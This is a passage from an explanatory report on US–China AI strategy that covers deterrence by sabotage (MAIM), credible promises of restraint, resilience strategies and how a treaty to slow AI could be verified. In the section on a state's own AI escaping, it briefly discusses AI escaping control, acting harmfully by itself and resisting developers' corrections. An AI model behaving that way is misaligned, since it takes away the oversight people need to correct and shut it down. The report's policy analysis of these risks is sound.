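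Deterrence also needs a red line, a limit that the other side knows it must not cross. Critics say AI has no clear one. A developer could automate its research a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Abecassis and others call this "salami slicing". AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic while people still do much of the work, and it would be hard to name the day when that crossed a line.

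Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named recursion as a red line. They think disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation with nobody in charge. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a state could react, and that a recursion might be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave enough time to act.

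They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

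These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they all concern events that both sides can see, such as a blackout or a jet in another country's airspace. An AI company could automate the last part of its research without anyone outside noticing. The rival would then be unsure both where the line was and whether anyone had crossed it.

A state could mistakenly attack or mistakenly hold back. In the worked example with s = 0.5, attacking is the better choice once π exceeds 24%. Two competent analysts might read the same reports and estimate π at 15% and 35%, and so disagree about whether to attack. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who wrote an early critique of MAIM at the research organisation RAND, warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say that any race to superintelligence creates this danger and that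 MAIM's inspections would reduce it.

Abecassis considers this answer circular. States are supposed to accept inspections because they fear sabotage, but a rival can't threaten sabotage convincingly until it can monitor the red line, which requires the inspections. Spying partly solves this problem. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax", so a capable state can probably already see some of its rivals' work, though it could misunderstand what it sees. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence.

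MIRI's remedy is to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres, which are much easier to see than a research method. Abecassis accepts that states would then have to give up or delay some of AI's benefits. An earlier line would also make the threat harder to believe, because few governments would risk war over a data centre that might produce something dangerous years later. In the formula, an earlier line makes the rival's activity easier to judge but lowers π at the moment of decision.

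### Would sabotage stop a project?

Critics also question s, the chance that an attack works. In *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even success would leave it worse off. MAIM depends mainly on denial, at least on the lower rungs of the ladder, but he thinks sabotage would usually only delay a rival's project.

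His example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. It probably affected only about 11% of those it could have affected. AI developers would also notice many problems during training and could go back to an earlier version. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries' progress but never stopped it. He acknowledges that the sample is limited.

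Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild data centres or move its training elsewhere. Advances in distributed training, which spreads the work over many sites, could make a project harder to find and disable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that developers do not build frontier AI this way today. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in enormous buildings, and a powerful state could interrupt a rival's supply of the best chips for months or years. A state that tried to protect all of this would spend so much time and money that it would fall behind in the race. Delaney agrees that compute is currently very centralised. He adds that China might not have to destroy anything, because it could claim to have planted hidden flaws in American models, and the American military might then be afraid to rely on them.

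If sabotage only causes a delay, the formula overstates its value. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of disrupting the project, but the delay prevents only 40% of the harm the project would otherwise do. The effective value of s is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The attack prevents an expected harm of 9.6 at a cost of 12, so it isn't worthwhile.

The usefulness of a delay depends on what the attacker fears. If it fears being half a year behind when an intelligence explosion begins, a six-month delay may be enough to let it catch up. If it mainly fears that the rival will lose control of its AI, a delay only postpones the problem unless someone uses the time to improve alignment. The attacker might then have to strike repeatedly. If each attack carried a 5% chance of war, five attacks would carry a combined chance of about 23%.

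Defenders could also reduce s deliberately. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the whole system of AI development more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues advise. A resilient project is a less tempting target, but its owner also has less reason to hold back. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

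### Would sabotage lead to war?

A state threatened with sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

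In the worked example, doubling e from 5% to 10% raises the break-even value of s from 40% to 73%. The United States could try to bring this about by committing to massive retaliation while also fortifying its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM would be without an agreement on red lines and escalation.

International norms also discourage an attack. Most governments regard training AI as legitimate and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM would require nearly reversing these attitudes. Iran has since bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, so such attacks now have a precedent. But neither Gulf state has nuclear weapons, and an attack on American or Chinese soil would be far more dangerous.

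Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials understand what superintelligence could do. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also reject the complaint by Rehman and his colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They think that description fits the state seeking total dominance, while a rival that threatens its project is defending itself. They argue that states will be tempted to attack anyway if one of them approaches superintelligence, and that a clear escalation ladder at least gives the two sides a chance to stop at a low rung.

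Their answer on escalation is reasonable if the attacks would happen with or without MAIM. But some of the measures meant to make MAIM safer would also make attacking more attractive. Moving data centres away from cities and developing better cyberattacks should both make war less likely. If they cut e from 5% to 2%, the attacker's expected loss in the example falls from 12 to 6, and attacking becomes worthwhile at a 20% chance of success instead of 40%. This makes the threat more believable, as MAIM's supporters want, but it would also give a state acting on faulty intelligence less reason to hesitate.

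In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways in which the pressure to attack could lead to war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. According to a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. Supporters of racing and of MAIM both tend to encourage these beliefs.

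Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting one. The formula suggests why the leader may be a greater danger than the laggard, which is the attacker in most discussions of MAIM. A state that already had AGI might be better at sabotage, which would raise s, and better able to discourage retaliation, which would lower e. At s = 0.8 and e = 0.02, with the other numbers unchanged, an attack would prevent an expected harm of 24 and cause an expected harm of 6. A strategy meant to prevent a monopoly might then help the first state with AGI to keep one.

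### Would the leader back down?

The formula shows when a rival has reason to attack. For deterrence to succeed, the leader must also prefer stopping to racing. Rehman and his colleagues doubt that it would, because it loses its programme whether it stops or is successfully sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Abecassis agrees that a mere delay looks like a weak threat against a state that expects either to dominate the world or to be dominated.

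To see the problem, suppose the leader would gain 100 from success and would lose 20 if a rival wrecked its project. Suppose also that the rival is sure to attack, and that the attack brings a 5% chance of a war costing the leader 200. Its expected payoff from racing is

100(1 − s) − 20s − 0.05 × 200 = 90 − 120s

If stopping is worth 0, the leader will race unless s, the attack's chance of success, is above 75%. In the earlier example, the rival had reason to attack once s was above 40%. If s is between 40% and 75%, the threat doesn't stop the leader from racing, and the rival attacks.

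This gap narrows if the leader fears its own project. If worries about losing control cut the value of racing from 100 to 50, the leader stops once s is above 57%. Deterrence therefore works best on a government that already has doubts. Abecassis acknowledges that it could also work on a cautious government that dreads losing a huge investment.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat can be useful even if the leader ignores it. Rivals could reserve the threat of severe sabotage for a recursion, which would encourage the leader to choose safer methods. The leader would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it fortified its project and refused all inspections, its rivals would know that it was making a bid for dominance and could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue in practice when faced with such a response.

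The argument about safer methods is the best of these, because the leader would have to give up much less than its whole programme. The argument about protection is weaker. Every improvement in the leader's defences lowers s, and if s falls far enough, rivals can no longer threaten the project. They would therefore have good reason to attack before the defences were finished.

Domestic politics could also make a leader more or less willing to settle. Wildeford and Delaney note that opponents could portray a settlement as giving in to blackmail, while public fear of war could push a government to settle too easily. In his later review, Delaney suggests that Washington could save face by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. He also thinks Washington would be more willing to stop if China agreed to stop too, and that China probably would agree if it feared superintelligence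 enough to attack.

### How likely is MAIM to work?

In a review published in December 2025, three months after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, Delaney gives rough odds for a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage.

- China comes to expect that it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence: about 70%.
- If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months: about 60%.
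- If so, the United States backs down to avoid a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying these gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM will significantly slow AI development. He doesn't calculate the chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, but the same figures put it at about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Such an attack wouldn't necessarily lead to world war, since the two countries might keep sabotaging each other at a lower level, but this dangerous outcome is not much less likely than the intended one.

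These are one analyst's judgements, and he acknowledges how uncertain they are. They also leave out the possibility that the threat deters the United States from ever trying to race, so China never has to attack. That would be the best result for MAIM's supporters, and it would make their case stronger than the 25% suggests.

Delaney thinks that whether governments should encourage MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to solve alignment without a slowdown, and how much worse or better it would be to share the future with China than to have the United States dominate it. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some physical strikes to get one, while someone who expects it to be fairly easy has little reason to take that risk.

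Even if the two countries reached a standoff, each would worry that the other was preparing a secret breakout. Delaney thinks whether the standoff lasted would depend crucially on verification, because a state that can't tell whether its rival is complying is under pressure to cheat first.

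## Can rivals reassure each other without a treaty?

A state that fears an attack on its AI projects could try to remove its rival's reason for attacking. If China expects American superintelligence to leave it defenceless, the United States could promise never to use the technology that way. But the commitment problem makes such a promise hard to believe. Several American researchers think rivals can still reassure each other without a treaty. Some look for promises that would harm a state that broke them. Others want states to become so hard to hurt that they have less need for promises.

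### What makes a promise believable?

Peaceful and aggressive governments can both say they mean no harm, so a rival learns little from hearing it. A signal becomes credible when a state that means harm would lose more by sending it than one that doesn't.

Patell and Guest give an AI example based on escrow, an arrangement in which a third party holds assets for others. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. As long as it behaved peacefully, it could use them remotely to train and run models as usual. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement would therefore be a serious loss to a government that planned to attack, while only inconveniencing one that didn't.

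In Patell and Guest's model, the forfeit must be at least as large as the gain from dominance. Suppose an aggressive American government values dominance over its rival at 100. If attacking meant losing chips worth 60, the government would still gain 40, so the rival shouldn't feel safe. If the chips were worth 120, the government would lose 20 by attacking, so it would leave the rival alone.

The rival still can't tell what kind of government it faces, because both kinds would accept the escrow to avoid a preventive war. But it doesn't need to know, since attacking would no longer leave it better off.

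Spending money that the state can't recover is much less useful. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 40. A peaceful government would pay up to 40 to avoid it. An aggressive one would pay up to 140, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of dominance. No price exists that only the peaceful government would pay. (Such spending is better at showing that a state is willing to fight. Mobilising troops is expensive, and a state that cared little about a crisis would be unlikely to do it.)

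Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to four kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Value for showing restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Probably too weak alone |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a base abroad | Poor, since an aggressive state would pay too |
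| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining the base | Poor, for the same reason |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its promise | Chips in escrow | More promising, if the forfeit is large enough |

### What could Washington promise?

Patell and Guest want to reduce the fear of "trampling", their word for using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. They present restraint as a way to protect the United States from a preventive war, rather than as a favour to its rivals. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even where this made them less suited to winning a nuclear war.

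The promise doesn't have to be perfect, because a rival may already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to trample its rivals. Suppose Beijing puts the chances of these three things at 80%, 60% and 60%, which makes the overall chance of being trampled about 29%. In the earlier example, where a preventive attack had an even chance of working, attacking was the better choice once the chance of harm exceeded 24%. If American reassurance lowered only the chance that the United States would misuse its advantage, from 60% to 45%, the overall chance would fall to about 22%, and Beijing would do better to wait.

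Diplomacy is the easiest place to start. Regular talks can draw attention to shared benefits, such as cures for diseases, and can help Washington find out whether its rivals believe what it says. In November 2024, American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes this as a modest agreement that could lead to talks about restraint in advanced AI. The agreement probably required neither country to give up much, so it is only weak evidence that they would accept a limit that did. Patell and Guest regard diplomacy as a complement to stronger measures.

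A more technical option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. Patell and Guest think this would have some value as a signal even if Americans could easily get around it. A real guarantee would be much harder, because the AI would have to refuse to help violate that sovereignty even when its own government ordered it to, and developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably. China would also need to know that no secret model lacked the rule. Even a model that followed the rule might contribute to research that people later used to build a weapon. Limits built into chips could help keep dangerous capabilities out of AI systems, but they may take several years to develop.

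Washington could also change its own institutions. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and stop the Pentagon from hiding AI weapons programmes from most of Congress. It could require the president to consult Congress before using force, and tighten the rules that let presidents delay reporting covert action. These steps would make a surprise attack more awkward for a president, but the wording of any new law would matter. A 2014 war-powers bill that never passed covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. New rules for AI weapons could also backfire if rivals took them as a sign that such weapons were close.

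Patell and Guest call three further options speculative.

- Escrow raises questions about how much to hand over and when the owner should get it back. An aggressive state might also take its assets back by force, although the host could try to destroy them first.
- Active shields are weapons with built-in limits that prevent their use in a first strike. They would have to make up a large share of the American arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool them about who had attacked. Stopping a missile from entering a particular country's airspace would be easier, because the weapon would only need to know where it was.
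- Automatic degradation would disable important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, if the United States struck first. It has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The danger is that an enemy could fake the evidence and trigger the punishment.

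Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they aren't sure that it should. They expect no single measure to be enough, but think several together might be. Even the whole package would probably not completely reassure a rival that was certain both that Washington would get a decisive advantage and that Washington wanted to use it to trample other countries. They think restraint could help considerably if the rival's doubts were more ordinary.

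### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr combines promises with preparations that would still be useful if the promises failed. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts.

- Restraint and reassurance. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They also coordinate on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
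- Awareness. The United States learns as much as it can about AI elsewhere, especially in China, and gets better at tracing attacks and spotting misuse or loss of control.
- Investment. It keeps developing and applying AI, so that it never falls decisively behind and feels driven to do something desperate.
- Resilience. It disperses, conceals and protects its AI infrastructure, and prepares the rest of society with stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and work on alignment.

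The last part matters most to Mazarr, who thinks Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

He prefers this strategy to MAIM's threats of sabotage, partly because, he says, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But an attacker might not need to hit hundreds if frontier AI stays as centralised as MAIM's supporters expect.

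Mazarr also objects that MAIM gets the logic of nuclear deterrence backwards. In his account, the Cold War superpowers never fought each other directly because neither could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither had much to gain by striking first. MAIM would instead keep both sides permanently ready to strike first. He wants each country to be able to absorb an attack and respond, which would give both more time to think in a crisis.

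Mazarr's strategy depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps and unevenly across fields. A country might pull ahead in programming while gaining much less in biology, where experiments are slow and results are hard to predict. New discoveries would need testing, and factories would have to make the resulting products. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one state gained the power to dominate the rest or its rival had an obvious reason to attack. He also thinks neither Washington nor Beijing is acting as if such a moment were near.

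METR's findings from late 2026 support the view that AI progress is uneven more than the view that it is slow. Faster progress would give governments less time to harden power grids and disperse data centres. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could make a state fear strategic defeat and change its behaviour.

His aims also conflict. He wants the United States to hide parts of its AI infrastructure and to know as much as possible about China's. If China followed the same advice, each side would be trying to watch a rival that was getting better at hiding.

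### Riding out the race

The RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. Their strategy, AGI Rideout, doesn't aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says countries may behave unpredictably because so much depends on what they expect from the future, which leaves plenty of room for misunderstanding.

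They want to make the AI ecosystem resilient enough that a crisis or an attack would not disrupt American technological progress. Washington would then be under less pressure to strike first to protect its programme.

Frelinger and Mueller want to deter conflicts that AI itself could fuel. A state whose armed forces suddenly improved might see an opportunity for aggression, or might escalate a crisis that it would once have settled. To prevent this, they want the United States to be able to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities even when those capabilities change quickly, so that even a rival with better AI would have no opportunity to exploit it. This should help if the technology moves slowly enough for countermeasures to keep up. But some countermeasures could themselves look threatening, as the security dilemma predicts.

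The last aim is to leave future leaders as many choices as possible in a world with advanced AI. Washington wouldn't have to bet on when AGI will arrive or what form it will take. In the interview, Mueller says most of their argument would hold even if advanced AI were not a single general system.

Chessen (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage*, also tries to keep options open. He describes seven typical strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each rests on unsettled assumptions. He warns that a government can lose options by committing too late as well as too early. This is a problem for any strategy of keeping options open, because a government that waited to see whether AI could automate research might miss the best time to agree on a slowdown.

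### Restraint as a smaller foreign policy

In their CSIS paper, Lonergan and Jensen call for restraint in an older sense from American foreign policy, meaning fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to diplomacy, trade and the economy at home. They want Washington to invest in data, computing power, energy and supply chains, and to loosen regulation so that technology companies can grow. They don't ask anyone to hold back AI.

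Lonergan and Jensen would also rely less on trade restrictions against China, because China can retaliate. They note that it controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of the world's rare earths, both of which matter for AI hardware. They expect AI-powered drones to replace some soldiers, so the defence budget could shrink without reducing combat power. In their view, the Trump administration's support for AI investment fits this strategy, but its overseas raids, restrictive trade and immigration policies, and threats to research do not.

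The United States might look less threatening to Beijing if it fought fewer wars and imposed fewer chip controls. But it would still be building AI as fast as it could, perhaps faster than before, and a Chinese government that feared being overpowered would worry more about American AI labs than American military bases. Lonergan and Jensen's confidence rests mainly on nuclear deterrence, which, if it holds, means neither country needs to panic about the other's progress in AI. Their strategy offers China little reassurance if AI undermines that deterrence.

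### Would promises survive a breakthrough?

Patell and Guest take this objection seriously. They call one part of it the power shift problem, where powerful AI could make today's penalties trivial. In the chip example, a forfeit of 120 was enough when dominance was worth 100. If a breakthrough raised the value of dominance to 500, an aggressive government would give up the chips and attack.

They suggest increasing the amount in escrow as the American economy grows, or using assets that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical objects. The assets could also stay in escrow for a fixed period after the breakthrough, giving rivals time to catch up or negotiate. The promise might only have to last until then. These ideas are reasonable, but a government about to dominate the world seems very unlikely to hold back for the sake of historical objects.

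The other part is the type shift problem. Leaders are replaced, and power may change the ones who stay. In the model, suppose the rival would lose 40 from a war now and 200 from being trampled later. It will hold off only if it sees no more than a 20% chance (40/200) that a restrained American government will turn aggressive by the time the US has the advantage. If each new president had an independent 10% chance of turning aggressive, the combined risk would be 19% after two changes of president and 27% after three. Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy could provide fresh evidence about American aims, but Beijing couldn't learn from it who will win a later election.

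Promises of restraint may also weaken before the breakthrough. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents a game in which two states first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. They then choose repeatedly whether to comply with mutual restraint, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. As AGI seems to get closer, each state has less time left to punish the other for cheating.

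For example, suppose a state gains 10 by cheating, the other side discovers it after a year, and punishment then takes away 3 a year until AGI arrives. With six years left, the punishment adds up to 15, which outweighs the gain, but with three years left it adds up to only 6, so the state is better off cheating. The RAND researchers conclude that when AGI is close, penalties may work only if they affect what a state gets after it arrives, and they want governments to develop such penalties early. Losing chips held abroad could be one, as long as the state couldn't take them back.

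Mazarr answers the objection in two ways. He doubts that there will be a single breakthrough, and he wants each side to remain able to retaliate if the other breaks its word. Frelinger and Mueller would also rely on resilience and countermeasures, which don't depend on a rival's good faith. These measures answer the objection better than a stronger promise would, but only while defences can keep pace with the leader's AI. Lonergan and Jensen don't discuss how a promise would survive a breakthrough, and would fall back on nuclear weapons.

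### What if a state's own AI escapes?

A government's promise about how it will use its AI is worth little if it loses control of that AI. In the earlier example, reassurance cut the chance of trampling to about 22%, just below the 24% at which Beijing had reason to attack. Suppose Beijing also sees a 10% chance that American AI will escape and do as much harm as trampling would. The total chance of harm is then about 30%, and Beijing again has reason to attack. If Beijing put the risk of escape at 25%, it would have reason to attack even if it completely trusted American intentions.

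Patell and Guest designed their measures to prevent war between states, and they offer no general answer to the risk of losing control of AI. Some of the research they call for would help, since making AI follow its specification reliably is also a large part of alignment. But they warn that one option, a permanent guarantee, could make accidents worse. Each AI system would have to pass the rule on to its successors and resist attempts to remove it, which would make it harder for developers to correct a system that had learned the wrong aims.

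In February 2026 Mazarr predicted that dangerous incidents, including some in which AI caused harm by itself, might begin within months. The Hugging Face intrusion followed in July. His strategy includes stronger cybersecurity, which might limit the damage from such an incident, and better monitoring, which might have shown sooner whose agents were responsible. It also includes work on alignment and control, but he gives no rule for when a developer should stop. He expects a series of separate dangers that a prepared society can survive, but an AI much more capable than the people trying to contain it may not be that kind of danger.

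Some kinds of resilience could help an AI system that had escaped human control. If a country spread its AI infrastructure over many hidden and well-defended sites, the infrastructure would be harder for China to destroy, but perhaps also harder for the country's own officials to shut down in an emergency.

Frelinger and Mueller's summary of Rideout does not mention loss of control among the dangers. This is a serious gap, because their definition of AGI includes AI that can do much of the work of improving itself with little human involvement, and their strategy would not slow its arrival. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues more broadly for making resilience and risk management central to national AI strategy. But even a resilient country could face an accident from which it can't recover.

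The CSIS paper has no answer either. Lonergan and Jensen mention the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants AI to be provably aligned with human preferences, and Nick Bostrom, who fears that competition without global governance increases the risk of catastrophe. They also mention Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who favours open research and decentralised development, but don't choose between these views. Their call for looser regulation could leave the government with less power to stop a dangerous project.

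The game in RAND's study suggests that rivals can partly reassure each other without a treaty, because a state that expects to share in a catastrophe has some reason not to cause one. That fear is a weaker restraint on a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first. The study also recommends registers of computing power, licences, inspections of facilities and reports of incidents, so that a state can show its rival what its own companies are doing. A government needs much the same information to notice that one of those companies is losing control of its AI.

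## Could an agreement to slow or stop be verified?

A state that agrees to limit its AI needs to know whether its rival is keeping to the same limit. There are four main kinds of limit, and some are harder to verify than others.

- A halt stops frontier development everywhere. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define it as a worldwide moratorium that lasts until researchers have good reason to believe that progress can resume without a catastrophe. They think this could take decades.
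- A cap on training limits the compute that anyone may use to make a model. In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an international agency sets the cap and can lower it as algorithms improve.
- A conditional pause begins only if tests find a dangerous capability. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out such a scheme for leading developers, and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AGI laboratories should pause in that case.
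- An agreed pace slows development without stopping it. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), describes pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability, either in one country or worldwide. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged laboratories to negotiate a pace among themselves and let third parties verify it, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

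A cap is the easiest of these to check, because inspectors can count chips and work out how much computing those chips could have done. A conditional pause and an agreed pace both depend on what an AI can do, which is hard to predict before training and could be hidden by a developer afterwards. A halt requires both a cap and some control over research, since better methods can make AI more capable without more compute.

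### Two public statements

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't specify how governments would verify or enforce the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from MIRI meant to fill that gap.

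The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asks for much less. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI progress, in case that becomes necessary, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories warn that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (thezvi), which reproduces the letter, counts 1,224 signatories, all employees of leading AI laboratories. They include senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

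OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but this was easy to do because it commits no company to any limit. Still, its request makes sense even for people who oppose a halt. Barnett and Scher make a similar request for the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, which they call an "Off Switch". They argue that it should be uncontroversial for humanity to be able to stop, whether or not it ever decides to.

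### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of superintelligence while letting people keep using today's AI. The main limits they propose are on training, measured in FLOP.

| Type of training | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- |
| New model, below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report their code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
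| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model made before the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The limit of 10^24 operations is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as many, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because they expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect.

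The treaty would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility. Each state would hand over a register of the location, type and number of these chips within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models.

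The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and training models across many sites. This is the most controversial part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about it. They think it is necessary because the compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. Without limits on research, even home computers would eventually become dangerous.

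The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. If a state broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but as a last resort they could sabotage, seize or bomb its AI hardware. States would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression. It is doubtful that a nuclear power under attack would keep that promise, for the same reasons that threats of sabotage are dangerous without a treaty.

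Part of the draft is also out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence merely by running. That made it reasonable to concentrate on training. By late 2026, METR was attributing most of the acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI. If existing models can speed up forbidden research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask the models to do, which is much harder than detecting a large training run. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and gave it as a reason not to wait.

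### How could states check?

No single method could verify such an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks: stopping misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, making sure that new chips reach monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They compared eight sets of proposals, including 2025 studies led by Mauricio Baker and Ben Harack, and found that most of the effort had gone into the monitored chips. They expect verification to fail first on the hidden chips.

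| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip supply records | Who bought how many chips | Sales records exist, but no common register | Smuggling and resale |
| Satellites and power data | Large data centres | In use | May miss sites below about 10,000 chips |
| On-site inspection | Which chips a site holds | Usable now | Needs access and many inspectors |
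| Devices on or near chips | What the chips are doing | Mostly needs development | States may tamper with them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and research | Familiar from other fields | People can lie or stay silent |

#### Chip supply records

New AI chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could shut down the factories. China's growing chip industry makes tracking harder, but a secret factory for advanced chips would be very difficult to build today.

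Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

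A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would hold only 0.05% of the world's total, so an inventory that was 99.9% complete could still miss two such clusters. Sales records help narrow the search, but they can't prove that no secret cluster exists.

#### Power and satellites

An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts (MW), excluding cooling and other equipment. A site of that size has conspicuous cooling units, and the largest sites also need substations and heavy power lines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

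A state could also hide a data centre inside a facility that already uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted one. A serious search might have to go this far, so satellites are most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

#### On-site inspection

People inside a building can quickly tell whether it is a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and periodic visits leave gaps in monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which includes taking sample chips apart and looking for active deception, is not yet feasible. Scher and colleagues would at first keep inspectors at declared sites all the time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps two resident inspectors at each American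 nuclear power plant.

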